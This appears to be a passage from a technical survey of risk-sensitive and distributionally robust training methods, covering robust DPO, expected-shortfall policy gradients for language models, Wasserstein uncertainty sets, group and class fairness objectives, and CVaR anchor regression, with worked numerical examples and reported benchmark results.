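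*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri et al., 2025) replaces the average DPO loss with its worst case over a KL ball or a Wasserstein ball around the distribution of comparisons. The KL version only reweights comparisons, so it is law-invariant in the loss. It can still cover a change of annotators, because some labels in the dataset usually go against the majority taste and can be given more weight. The Wasserstein ball also contains altered comparisons, and the worst case depends on how the loss responds to those alterations, so the Wasserstein version is not law-invariant.

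Xu and colleagues train on approximations of both objectives. For the KL version, they fix a temperature τ and weight each comparison in proportion to e^(ℓ/τ), where ℓ is its loss. If we hold the weights constant while computing the gradient, this is tilted empirical risk minimisation with t = 1/τ, which is law-invariant but not coherent. They use temperatures from 0.1 down to 0.005. At 0.005, a comparison with a loss 0.1 higher than another's gets e²⁰ (about 485 million) times its weight. A handful of comparisons then determine almost all of each update, so the weighted distribution is far from the data.

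For the Wasserstein version, Xu and colleagues add a penalty to the average loss, proportional to the root mean square of the loss's gradient with respect to the data. For a simplified class of models, they prove that the error in the learned parameters falls at least as fast as n^(−1/4) for both versions, where n is the number of comparisons, compared with n^(−1/2) for ordinary DPO. Halving the error bound takes 16 times as much data with either version and 4 times as much with ordinary DPO. They leave open whether a better analysis would close this gap.

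They simulated changes in preferences with reward models instead of different groups of people. In one test, they trained the small language model GPT-2 on comparisons that mostly rewarded fearful text, with a weight of 0.1 on anger, and then raised the weight on anger in the evaluation. DPO did best near the training mixture but got much worse as the weight on anger rose, while both new methods stayed stable. In another test, they trained a 1-billion-parameter model on pairs of qualities such as truthfulness and complexity and evaluated it on five scores, three of which were not used in training. Both methods beat DPO on all five.

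In the last test, Xu and colleagues trained Llama models on comparisons labelled by a reward model and evaluated them on six public benchmarks. The table gives percentage scores for three of the benchmarks and the average of all six. Where they report two settings for a method, the table shows the setting with the higher average.

| Model and method | Instruction following | Mathematics | Multistep reasoning | Average of six |
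|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, DPO | 48 | 8 | 35 | 28.3 |
| 1 billion, KL | 56 | 8 | 32 | 29.3 |
| 1 billion, Wasserstein | 52 | 9 | 34 | 29.2 |
| 3 billion, DPO | 55 | 8 | 36 | 33.0 |
| 3 billion, KL | 74 | 19 | 35 | 38.7 |
| 3 billion, Wasserstein | 62 | 6 | 36 | 34.0 |
| 8 billion, DPO | 62 | 3 | 44 | 36.8 |
| 8 billion, KL | 75 | 22 | 36 | 42.0 |

The KL version makes big gains on the two larger models, but these are hard to attribute to protection against distribution shifts, because no reweighting of the training comparisons would produce the problems in a mathematics exam. The evaluation also leaves out the models before preference training, so KL training may have improved them or only damaged them less than DPO did.

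Exponential weighting also gives more weight to mislabelled comparisons. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts*, try to prevent this by multiplying each loss by a factor before tilting. A small classifier estimates how likely each response is to come from the distribution people prefer, and the factor is low for examples that look unlike that distribution. The resulting objective, DoRA, depends on the content of the responses, so it is no longer law-invariant in the original loss.

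With DPO as the base method, DoRA raised the win rate from 72.9% to 75.4% on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but only from 74.8% to 75.4% on the 7-billion-parameter Mistral. Robust DPO, an earlier method that corrects for flipped labels, reached 74.2% on Llama and 77.8% on Mistral. On Mistral, DoRA lost 21.4% of comparisons and Robust DPO lost 20.0%, although Zhu and colleagues write that DoRA loses least often of all the methods.

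### A policy gradient for the worst responses

We can reduce rare bad outputs by minimising the expected shortfall of the loss over responses sampled from the model. Let ℓ(y) be the loss of response y, usually the negative of a reward, and let π_θ(y) be its probability. The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula gives the objective η + E[(ℓ(y) − η)₊]/α, minimised over η. Here the parameters θ affect the objective only through the probabilities π_θ(y), because the loss of each response is fixed.

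For any function g, the gradient of E[g(y)] is the sum of g(y)∇π_θ(y) over all responses. Since ∇π_θ = π_θ∇log π_θ, this equals E[g(y)∇log π_θ(y)], which we can estimate from samples. As before, we can ignore the movement of the best threshold. The gradient of expected shortfall is therefore

E[(ℓ(y) − η)₊ ∇log π_θ(y)]/α.

A step against this gradient makes each response with a loss above η less likely, in proportion to how far its loss exceeds η. If ten sampled responses have the losses of the running example and α = 0.25, then η is 3. The response with loss 6 gets weight 3, the response with loss 4 gets weight 1, and the other eight have no effect.

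*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) describes three weaknesses of this estimator. It discards a fraction 1 − α of the samples. It never reinforces good results, a problem called "blindness to success" in earlier work. It can also be zero if the losses in the tail are all equal. Suppose a model answers correctly 70% of the time, with a loss of 1 for each wrong answer, and α = 0.2. The worst fifth of the samples are all wrong answers, so the threshold is 1 and every weight is zero, and training could begin only once accuracy exceeded 80%.

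One remedy, return capping, treats every result better than the threshold as if it were exactly at the threshold. This leaves the objective unchanged, since (ℓ − η)₊ is the larger of ℓ and η, minus η. We can then subtract an average from the weights without changing the expected gradient, because ∇log π_θ averages to zero. The ten capped losses are 6, 4 and eight 3s, with mean 3.4. The worst response now gets weight 2.6, the next 0.6, and the other eight −0.4 each, so training makes those eight more likely. Return capping uses the threshold of the best possible policy. This also avoids a flat tail at the start, but that threshold is generally unknown.

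Other methods sample difficult situations more often, which requires control over the environment, or predict during a trajectory whether it will end in the tail. Expected shortfall is the average of the tail quantiles, so Luo and Delage add a second estimate of it, computed from quantiles that a separate network learns from all the samples. In a maze with α = 0.1 and 20 trajectories per update, their method reliably learned the longer, safer route, while the plain estimator failed to learn a reasonable policy. Their method also did best on two other control tasks. They did not test language models, where one trajectory is a whole response and takes much more compute to generate.

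### One model for many levels of caution

Chaudhary and colleagues (2024) applied this objective to language models. Their method computes the average reward of the worst fraction α of responses to each prompt, and maximises the mean of these averages over prompts. The reward includes the penalty for departing from the starting model. The method ranks sampled responses by reward and trains on the lowest-ranked ones.

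A model trained in this way has a fixed α. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, instead train a single model that takes α as an input, so that a medical service and a creative-writing tool could use the same model with different levels of caution. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw prompts, and a level α for each.
2. Sample several responses to each prompt from the model set to that level.
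3. Let a second network predict the reward threshold for this prompt and level, and train it by threshold descent, as described earlier.
4. Update the language model with the policy gradient that follows from the threshold formula.

Writing α into the prompt gave little control. It worked better to store five sets of adjustments to some of the model's attention parameters and use a small network to mix them according to α. This added 1% to the parameter count and 8% to the training time.

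The main experiments used Pythia-70M, which has only 70 million parameters. Training used the levels 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and testing used the levels in between. The table shows the average safety score of the worst responses to prompts designed to elicit harm, with higher scores being better. For the trained models, the standard deviation across five runs is about 0.2.

| Model | Worst 20% | Worst 40% | Worst 60% | Worst 80% |
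|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | −2.83 | −2.66 | −2.60 | −2.38 |
| Fixed α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 6.62 | 7.55 | 8.74 |
| Fixed α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 8.68 | 9.06 | 9.14 |
| Separate model for each level | 8.58 | 8.73 | 9.10 | 9.21 |
| Risk-conditioned model | 8.54 | 8.71 | 9.08 | 9.19 |

The risk-conditioned model nearly matched the separate models, which use Chaudhary and colleagues' method. But a single model trained at α = 0.1 also nearly matched them at every level, so adjusting α offered almost no benefit on this task. The trade-off was clearer when the models had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. On the worst 80% of responses, the fixed model at α = 0.1 scored 0.79 and the risk-conditioned model scored 0.90, although the standard deviations were large, at 0.25 and 0.20.

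In these runs, a different group also partially replicated the earlier method. Training at α = 0.1 instead of 0.9 raised the score of the worst fifth by 2.9 points. It also raised the score of the worst 80%, where the model trained at 0.9 should have the advantage. Either that model had not finished learning, or the one trained at 0.1 had moved further from the starting model, which the reported scores do not penalize. The scores also measure only harmfulness, so an evasive answer can score well without being useful.

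### Trusting the reward in the tail

Most of these scores come from the same reward models that guided the training, a limitation Liu and colleagues acknowledge. As a check, they used another language model, Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, to rate safety. On the harm prompts, it rated the separately trained models above the risk-conditioned one in 52.5% to 56.4% of comparisons, so the two remained close. They also report that risk-conditioned models with 2.8 and 8 billion parameters performed comparably to separately trained ones.

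Errors in a reward model matter more under expected shortfall, because the tail consists of the responses the model scores lowest. Suppose 4% of responses are harmful and the reward model gives them all low scores, but it gives equally low scores to another 1% that are harmless. At α = 0.05, a fifth of the tail consists of harmless responses that training makes less likely. Giving a harmful response a high score is a worse error, because the response never enters the tail and no choice of α protects against it.

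Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, analyse learning when an adversary flips up to C preference labels over K rounds. They bound the total shortfall in performance by the sum of a term proportional to √(K/α) and a term proportional to C/α. Lowering α from 1 to 0.1 multiplies the first term by about 3.2 and the second by 10. Their algorithm limits the effect of flipped labels by giving less weight to comparisons in directions where the reward is still poorly known. The analysis assumes a reward that is linear in known features, and the experiments are simulations without language models.

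### Problems with checkable answers

In mathematics and programming, a simple rule can often check whether an answer is right, so the reward is 1 or 0 and no model of human preferences is needed. A standard method, GRPO, samples a group of responses to each question and compares each reward with the group's average. If every response is wrong, all the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

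Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *RiskPO*, put more weight on poor results. Because a single right-or-wrong reward has a flat tail, they bundle the responses to five questions and count the right answers. The objective gives weight 1 + ω to the lowest fifth of bundle scores, weight 1 to the next three fifths, and weight 0 to the highest fifth. These weights never decrease as results get worse, so after rescaling they define a spectral risk measure of the number of wrong answers. With ω = 1, this measure is 0.2 times expected shortfall at 0.2 plus 0.8 times expected shortfall at 0.8. The risk covers questions and responses together, as in the pooled case above.

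Suppose the lower threshold is two right answers and the upper one is three. With ω = 1, bundles with 0, 1 and 2 right answers get weights of −5, −3 and −1 in the policy gradient, and better bundles get 0. The thresholds carry over from earlier questions, so a bundle of five wrong answers still affects the gradient even if every response to the current questions was wrong. But all five responses in a bundle share one weight, so a right answer among four wrong ones also becomes less likely. These two effects may explain why bundles of five averaged 68.3% accuracy on two easier benchmarks, compared with 65.8% for single questions and 66.7% for bundles of ten.

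Ren and colleagues argue that their objective, RiskPO, keeps the model's responses varied because it ignores the questions on which the model already does best, and training reduces variety fastest when it reinforces responses that are already likely. In their experiments, responses stayed more varied with RiskPO than with GRPO. The average training reward was almost the same for both methods, but the lower tail of the rewards was clearly better with RiskPO.

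A model with 1.5 billion parameters trained with RiskPO averaged 46.7% accuracy on six hard mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for DAPO, the strongest alternative, and 40.4% for GRPO. Two of the benchmarks are AIME contests with 30 questions each. The RiskPO model solved 20 of these 60 questions and the DAPO model solved 17. This three-question difference accounts for 60% of the average gain over DAPO, because all six benchmarks count equally. On easier mathematics, programming and geometry, the gains over DAPO were at most one percentage point.

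Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, go in the opposite direction. For each question, their method, RS-GRPO, maximises

(1/t) log E[e^(tr)]

over the sampled responses, where r is the reward and t > 0. This lies between the average reward and the highest one. In terms of the loss −r, it is never above the mean, and it is strictly below it whenever the reward varies. A law-invariant coherent measure is never below the mean, so this objective is not coherent. It corresponds to tilted training with a negative t.

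Risk-seeking training is meant to encourage exploration. A pretrained model strongly favours certain approaches, and ordinary training can make the best approach even less likely if a mediocre one earns an above-average reward. Jiang and colleagues illustrate this with a choice among 100 actions, where the best action has a reward of 1 but training starts near one with a reward of 0.6. Ordinary training stayed at 0.6, while training with t of at least 4 found the best action. Beyond some point, increasing t slows learning.

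RiskPO and RS-GRPO are less opposed than they look, because with right-or-wrong rewards the RS-GRPO objective is risk-seeking over the responses to one question but risk-averse across questions. A question that the model answers correctly with probability p contributes log(1 + p(eᵗ − 1))/t to this objective. The function is concave in p, so 50% accuracy on each of two questions gives a higher value than 100% on one and 0% on the other. At t = 2, a small gain in accuracy adds 7.4 times as much near p = 0 as near p = 1.

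Ren and colleagues also tested a risk-seeking version of their objective, which improved accuracy less and made responses less varied. That version favours the highest bundle scores across all questions, and therefore favours the easy questions, so its weaker results are not evidence against RS-GRPO.

Jiang and colleagues, at ByteDance's research group Seed, experimented on openly available models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, not a deployed product. They measured pass@1, the chance that a single response is right, and pass@32, the chance that at least one of 32 is. For a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, RS-GRPO achieved an average pass@1 of 28.6%, compared with 26.6% for GRPO, and a pass@32 of 48.3%, compared with 45.3%. Two other methods designed for multiple attempts reached a higher pass@32, at 49.8% and 51.0%, but did not improve pass@1.

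About 8% of the test questions got no right answers from the same 7-billion-parameter model when it was trained with GRPO but some when it was trained with RS-GRPO, while 3% showed the reverse. Another 3% were always answered correctly with GRPO but only usually with RS-GRPO, while 1% showed the reverse. This trade-off is good if a program can check 32 attempts and keep a correct one, but less so for a user who sees a single answer to an easy question.

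## Shifts that reweighting cannot represent

Suppose two models predict the temperature in a field from two thermometers that agreed on every training day. Model A averages the two readings, and model B takes three times the first reading minus twice the second. Their predictions, and therefore their losses, are identical on every training day. These could be the ten losses of the running example, measured as absolute errors in degrees. If the second thermometer later reads one degree too high, A's prediction rises by half a degree and B's falls by two degrees.

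No objective calculated from the training losses can rank A above the other model. Law-invariant measures reweight examples by loss and worst-group training reweights named groups, but both reweight only days on which the thermometers agree. More data from the same source would not help, because the two models would have the same losses on the new days too. Ranking A higher requires some assumption about examples that the reference distribution never produces.

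### Moving examples at a cost

One such assumption is that future examples lie close to past ones. Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, define the type-p Wasserstein distance between distributions P and Q as

the infimum over π of (E_π[‖z − z′‖ᵖ])^(1/p),

where π is any way of pairing examples z from P with examples z′ from Q. If P and Q are piles of earth, this is the lowest cost of reshaping one into the other. Raising the second thermometer's reading by 1 on every day costs 1 for every p. Raising it by 10 on a tenth of the days also costs 1 if p = 1, but costs 3.2 if p = 2, so a type-2 ball allows fewer large errors.

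For a type-1 ball of radius ρ, the dual problem sets a price λ for each unit of distance. The worst-case expected loss is

the minimum over λ ≥ 0 of λρ + E[sup over z′ of (ℓ(z′) − λ‖z′ − z‖)].

This is an upper bound because any Q in the ball has a pairing with average distance at most ρ. The expected loss under Q is therefore at most λρ plus the average of ℓ(z′) − λ‖z′ − z‖, and the supremum replaces each z′ with the worst possible example, which can only increase that average. Under mild conditions, the best λ makes the bound exact.

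If the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, a penalty of L per unit of distance offsets any increase in loss from moving a point, and the bound becomes E[ℓ] + Lρ. Kuhn and colleagues derive the same bound from the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem, which expresses the type-1 distance between two distributions as the largest difference in expectation over all functions that change by at most 1 per unit of distance.

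In the thermometer example, suppose that only the readings can move. The slope of the absolute error is then ‖θ‖, the length of the vector of model weights, which is √0.5 = 0.71 for A and √13 = 3.61 for B. Moving each day's readings by ρ in the worst direction attains the bound, so the worst-case loss is the average loss plus ρ‖θ‖. At ρ = 0.5, the worst-case loss is 2.35 for A and 3.80 for B. The term ρ‖θ‖ is the same kind of parameter penalty as in the earlier result for linear models with corrupted data.

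For smooth losses and a small type-2 ball, the penalty is approximately ρ times the root mean square of the loss's gradient with respect to the example. This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Wasserstein preference training uses this penalty. In both cases, training penalises the sensitivity of the loss to changes in its inputs.

The worst-case loss over a fixed Wasserstein ball is coherent because it is the highest expected loss over a set of distributions. But here the loss is defined on all possible examples, including ones that never occurred in training. A and B have the same distribution of losses under P but different worst-case losses, so the measure is not law-invariant.

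The result depends on the distance the developer chooses. Recording the second thermometer in Fahrenheit would make each change in its reading count for 1.8 times as much. A ball that allows only inputs to move also assumes that the outcome stays the same when they do, which penalises models for responding correctly to their inputs. Suppose that y = 2x exactly and we train a model θx under absolute error. For θ between 0 and 2, the objective is (2 − θ)E|x| + ρθ. If ρ is larger than E|x|, the best θ is 0, and the model ignores its input.

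The radius needed to contain the true population can be impractically large. Kuhn and colleagues cite a result that the type-1 distance between a population on m dimensions and the closest distribution on N points cannot, in general, shrink faster than N^(−1/m). At that rate, halving the distance in ten dimensions takes 1,024 times as much data. But *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, by Li and colleagues, cites earlier work showing that a radius proportional to 1/√N is enough to cover sampling error for linear models.

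Their own bounds concern the loss after a real shift. For ordinary training, the bound includes L times the distance between the old and new distributions, and they give an example showing that this linear dependence cannot be improved. Using a Wasserstein ball lowers this term but adds a penalty that grows with the radius. If the shift has size 3 and the radius is 2, the term falls from 3L to L, so the bound improves only if the penalty is below 2L.

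Li and colleagues also study robust satisficing, which sets an acceptable loss and minimises how quickly the loss can exceed it as the distribution shifts. This can give a tighter bound if the direction of the shift is known but its size is badly underestimated.

### Shifts in the inputs alone

In other applications, some inputs may become more or less common while the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. The density ratio w then depends only on the input x, so if r(x) is the average loss at x, the expected loss after the shift is E[w(x)r(x)]. With w at most 1/α, the worst case is the expected shortfall of r(x) rather than of the individual losses. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong proposed training against such shifts to protect groups that they call latent covariate mixtures.

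Suppose the ten losses of the running example come from five inputs, each observed twice, with losses (0, 6), (0, 4), (1, 3), (1, 2) and (1, 2). The average losses are 3, 2, 2, 1.5 and 1.5. At α = 0.2, the expected shortfall of these averages is 3, compared with 5 for the individual losses. Ordinary expected shortfall is larger because it can raise the probability of the outcome that gave the loss of 6 without raising that of the other outcome at the same input, even if the outcome is a fair coin toss.

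The expected shortfall of r(x) is never higher than that of the individual losses, because they vary around r(x) with mean zero at every input, and such variation never lowers the risk. But the two can be equal. If the pairs are (0, 0), (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 3) and (4, 6), the worst case is the average of 4 and 6, which is 5 again. The two pairings contain the same ten losses but give different results, so this measure isn't law-invariant either.

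This restriction also avoids the earlier result that every law-invariant coherent measure ranks classifiers by their average error. Suppose again that 100 of 1,000 examples belong to a minority group. Classifier A makes 80 errors, all on the minority, and classifier B makes 10 on the minority and 90 on the rest. If the inputs reveal the group but nothing else about where the errors fall, A's average error is 0.8 at each minority input and 0 at the others, while B's is 0.1 at every input. Expected shortfall at 0.1 is then 0.8 for A and 0.1 for B, so B ranks as the better classifier despite making more errors overall.

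r(x) is hard to estimate because most inputs in real data occur only once, so the observed average loss at an input is just a single loss. Using these single losses as estimates of r(x) would give the ordinary expected shortfall. We therefore need a further assumption, for instance that nearby inputs have similar average losses, and a poor choice of "nearby" can hide a group with high losses.

This set also doesn't help if the outcomes change. Löhr and colleagues similarly note that expected shortfall reweights an estimated distribution and gives no protection if the true distribution of outcomes at an input lies outside the resulting set. They instead give each input its own KL ball of possible outcome probabilities, with a radius inversely proportional to the amount of similar training data. At a plausibility threshold of 0.05, the radius is 0.1 for an input with the equivalent of 30 similar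 examples and 1 for an input with three. The model is therefore more cautious about unfamiliar inputs, even when its training loss is low. This only works if the network's features distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones.

### Partial law invariance

If the input alone determines a loss, the expected shortfall of r(x) still depends only on that loss's distribution. This is an example of the partial law invariance that Shen and colleagues propose, which requires law invariance only for losses determined by a collection 𝒢 of events whose probabilities we trust.

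Kusuoka's theorem has a counterpart under a slightly stronger condition. Let Z be any loss whose average is zero given the events in 𝒢, such as noise around r(x). The stronger condition requires ρ(Z + X) = ρ(Z + Y) whenever X and Y have the same distribution and depend only on events in 𝒢. If 𝒢 has no atoms, a coherent measure with the Fatou property satisfies this condition exactly when it has the form

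ρ(X) = the supremum over m in ℳ of [∫ ES_α(E[X | 𝒢]) m(dα) + τ_m(X)].

Here E[X | 𝒢] is the average of X given the trusted events, which is r(x) if those events are the ones that depend on the input. As in Kusuoka's theorem, each m is a mixture of expected shortfalls. The correction τ_m accounts for the part of the loss that the trusted events do not determine. Adding a loss that depends only on 𝒢 to X does not change τ_m, so τ_m is zero for such losses. Without the correction, ρ is a law-invariant measure of r(x). If 𝒢 contains every event, E[X | 𝒢] is X and we recover Kusuoka's formula.

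Shen and colleagues use the entropic risk measure to show that it matters whether we average or apply the measure first. Averaging the loss given 𝒢 and then applying the measure penalises only variation between inputs, while applying the measure given 𝒢 and then averaging penalises only variation at the same input. A developer fine-tuning a language model faces the same choice between caution about its prompts and caution about its responses.

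We may also trust the distribution of each loss but not their joint distribution. Suppose each of two losses is 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. Their sum is 20 with probability 0.1 if the losses always occur together, and 10 with probability 0.2 if they never do. Shen and colleagues therefore allow a measure to be law-invariant for each loss alone without being law-invariant for their sum.

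### Separate risks for each class

Dentcheva and Tian (2025), in *Robust and Fair Multi-Class Classification via Systemic Risk*, treat classes in the way their later paper treats groups, with one coherent measure within each class and another across the results. If class i has share cᵢ and risk Rᵢ, and R̄ is the weighted average of these risks, one version is

R̄ + κ Σ cᵢ(Rᵢ − R̄)₊, with κ between 0 and 1.

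The second term penalises classes whose risk is above average. For three equally common classes with risks 1, 2 and 6, the average is 3 and the penalty is κ. At κ = 1 the objective is 4, which is the average risk when the third class makes up 5/9 of the data and the others 2/9 each. The objective therefore guards against changes in class proportions. The risk measure applied within each class also guards against some reweighting of that class's examples.

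Dentcheva and Tian report that their linear and kernel classifiers outperform ones trained on average loss when the training data are corrupted or mislabelled, and that the advantage grows with the number of classes. This contrasts with evidence that wrong labels harm expected-shortfall training more than ordinary training. Protection against changed proportions does not by itself explain resistance to wrong labels, and Dentcheva and Tian's result may not hold for neural networks.

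In their 2026 paper, Dentcheva and Tian extend the method to overlapping groups, such as groups defined by both sex and age. They rewrite the penalty as a sum of differences between pairs of groups, |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|, each weighted by the product of the two groups' shares. If each pair is counted once, this sum equals the original penalty for two groups, but not in general for more. With three equally common groups and risks of 1, 2 and 6, the sum is 10/9 instead of 1. The pairwise version is still coherent, because at κ = 1 it gives the expected value of the higher risk when two groups are drawn at random.

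A classifier is fair under the equalized odds criterion if, for people with the same true label, the probability of each prediction does not depend on their group. Equal risks across groups do not guarantee this. For example, a model may misclassify 10% of urgent patients in each of two groups, but send those patients home in one group and refer them to a routine clinic in the other.

### CVaR anchor regression

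Group objectives can also put too much weight on groups whose outcomes are hard to predict. Suppose a linear model is used on data from several environments, such as hospitals or city districts. Its expected squared error in environment e is μ_e² + σ_e², where μ_e is the mean of the prediction error and σ_e² is its variance. A large μ_e means that the model is systematically wrong in that environment, whereas a large σ_e² may reflect noise that no model could remove. Worst-group training uses only the sum of the two terms, so it does not distinguish between them.

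Anchor regression treats the two parts separately. An anchor is a variable associated with the shifts, here the label of the environment. If environment e has share w_e, the method minimises Σ w_e σ_e² + γ Σ w_e μ_e². At γ = 1 this is ordinary least squares, and a larger γ gives more protection against shifts. Londschien (2026), in *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts*, replaces the second average with an expected shortfall:

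Σ w_e σ_e² + γ ES_α(μ_e²).

The guarantee assumes that each environment adds a fixed shift δ_e to the variables, that the shift spreads through linear equations, and that the noise is uncorrelated with the anchor. Under a shift v, the prediction error is then a noise term plus k·v, where k is a vector that depends on b. The expected squared error after a new shift v is the average noise variance plus (k·v)². In training, the shift is δ_e, so μ_e² = (k·δ_e)².

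Ordinary anchor regression protects against an ellipsoid of shifts, namely every shift v with (k·v)² ≤ γ Σ w_e(k·δ_e)² for all k. The new method allows the environment weights w_e to rise by up to a factor of 1/α and protects against the union of the resulting ellipsoids. Londschien proves that the method's objective equals the highest expected squared error over this union.

If α is no larger than the share of the rarest environment, the union contains every mixture of the training shifts and their opposites, multiplied by √γ. At γ = 1 it already includes every training shift, along with shifts that never occurred in training and that no reweighting of the environments could produce.

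In one of Londschien's examples, there are two features, X₁ and X₂. Each is the sum of the environment's shift, a hidden factor (H₁ or H₂) and noise, and the outcome is H₁ + H₂ plus noise. The factors and the feature noise all have variance 1. Common environments, with 90% of the data, shift the first feature by 1 in either direction and have an outcome noise variance of 2. Rare environments shift the second feature by 3 in either direction and have an outcome noise variance of 1. From these assumptions we can calculate the exact expected squared errors:

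| Method | Common environments | Rare environments |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 3.22 | 3.17 |
| Worst-group training | 3.21 | 3.21 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 5 | 3.50 | 2.69 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 10 | 3.68 | 2.74 |
| CVaR anchor regression, γ = 1, α = 0.1 | 3.45 | 2.45 |

Ordinary anchor regression needs γ = 10 to cover the rare shifts, but it then also covers shifts of 3 in the first feature, which never occurred. Its error on the rare environments is lowest at γ = 5. CVaR anchor regression has lower errors in both kinds of environment than ordinary anchor regression at either value of γ.

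Worst-group training still has the lowest maximum error in the table, 3.21. It gives little protection against the rare shifts because the common environments are noisier and get about 91% of its weight. If a rare shift came with the average noise variance of 1.9, the error of worst-group training would be 4.11, compared with 3.35 for CVaR anchor regression. Londschien's guarantee uses this average noise, so it doesn't bound the error in an environment that is noisier than average. In the common environments, for example, the error is 3.45, which exceeds the guarantee of 3.35.

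The new method offers no advantage if the shifts have an elliptical distribution, such as a normal distribution centred at zero. It is then equivalent to ordinary anchor regression with a larger γ, but its estimates are noisier. In simulations of three non-elliptical cases, with 500 runs per setting, a smaller α lowered both the median and the 90th percentile of the error when there were at least 1,000 training examples. Environments with little data remain a problem, because estimating μ_e² from n examples overstates it by σ_e²/n on average. With σ_e² = 4 and n = 25, the excess is 0.16, which may be enough to put an environment in the tail by mistake.

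Londschien also tested the method on New York taxi fares. The models learned from 6.03 million trips in July 2019 to predict the logarithm of the total amount paid, using distance, duration, time, payment type and other features. The 261 pickup zones served as environments. The test data were 202,790 trips from 235 zones in April 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. Lowering α and γ together reduced the average loss on the worst tenth of zones, weighted by trips, for linear models, boosted trees and neural networks, while the overall average loss stayed similar.

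This test uses a real shift, but it compares settings with similar average losses in April 2020, and a developer in July 2019 could not have known those losses. The guarantee also covers only the linear models.

### Comparing the sets with real shifts

During a pandemic, people might take different taxi trips, or the same trip might cost a different amount. An uncertainty set that lets only the distribution of inputs shift covers the first change but not the second.

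With labelled data from both periods, a developer can estimate how much of a rise in loss is due to a change in the inputs and how much to a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. Suppose 90% of the old trips were short, with an average loss of 1, and 10% were long, with an average loss of 4. In the new data, half of the trips are long, with an average loss of 6, and short trips still have an average loss of 1. The overall loss rises from 1.3 to 3.5. Reweighting the old trips to the new proportions gives a loss of 2.5, so the developer would attribute 1.2 of the rise to the inputs and the other 1.0 to the changed relation.

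The split depends on which change we calculate first. If we keep the old proportions and change only the losses, the overall loss is 1.5, which attributes 0.2 to the relation and 2.0 to the inputs. Long trips became both more common and harder to predict, and part of the rise comes from the combination. The calculation also requires the same kinds of trip in both periods, so it cannot split the loss on a route that nobody took in the old data.

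Duchi and Namkoong's digit experiment shows how much this overlap matters. Adding a few typed images to the training data helped more than chi-square training did without them. A developer who can collect and label even a few examples from the new distribution should probably do so before choosing an uncertainty set.
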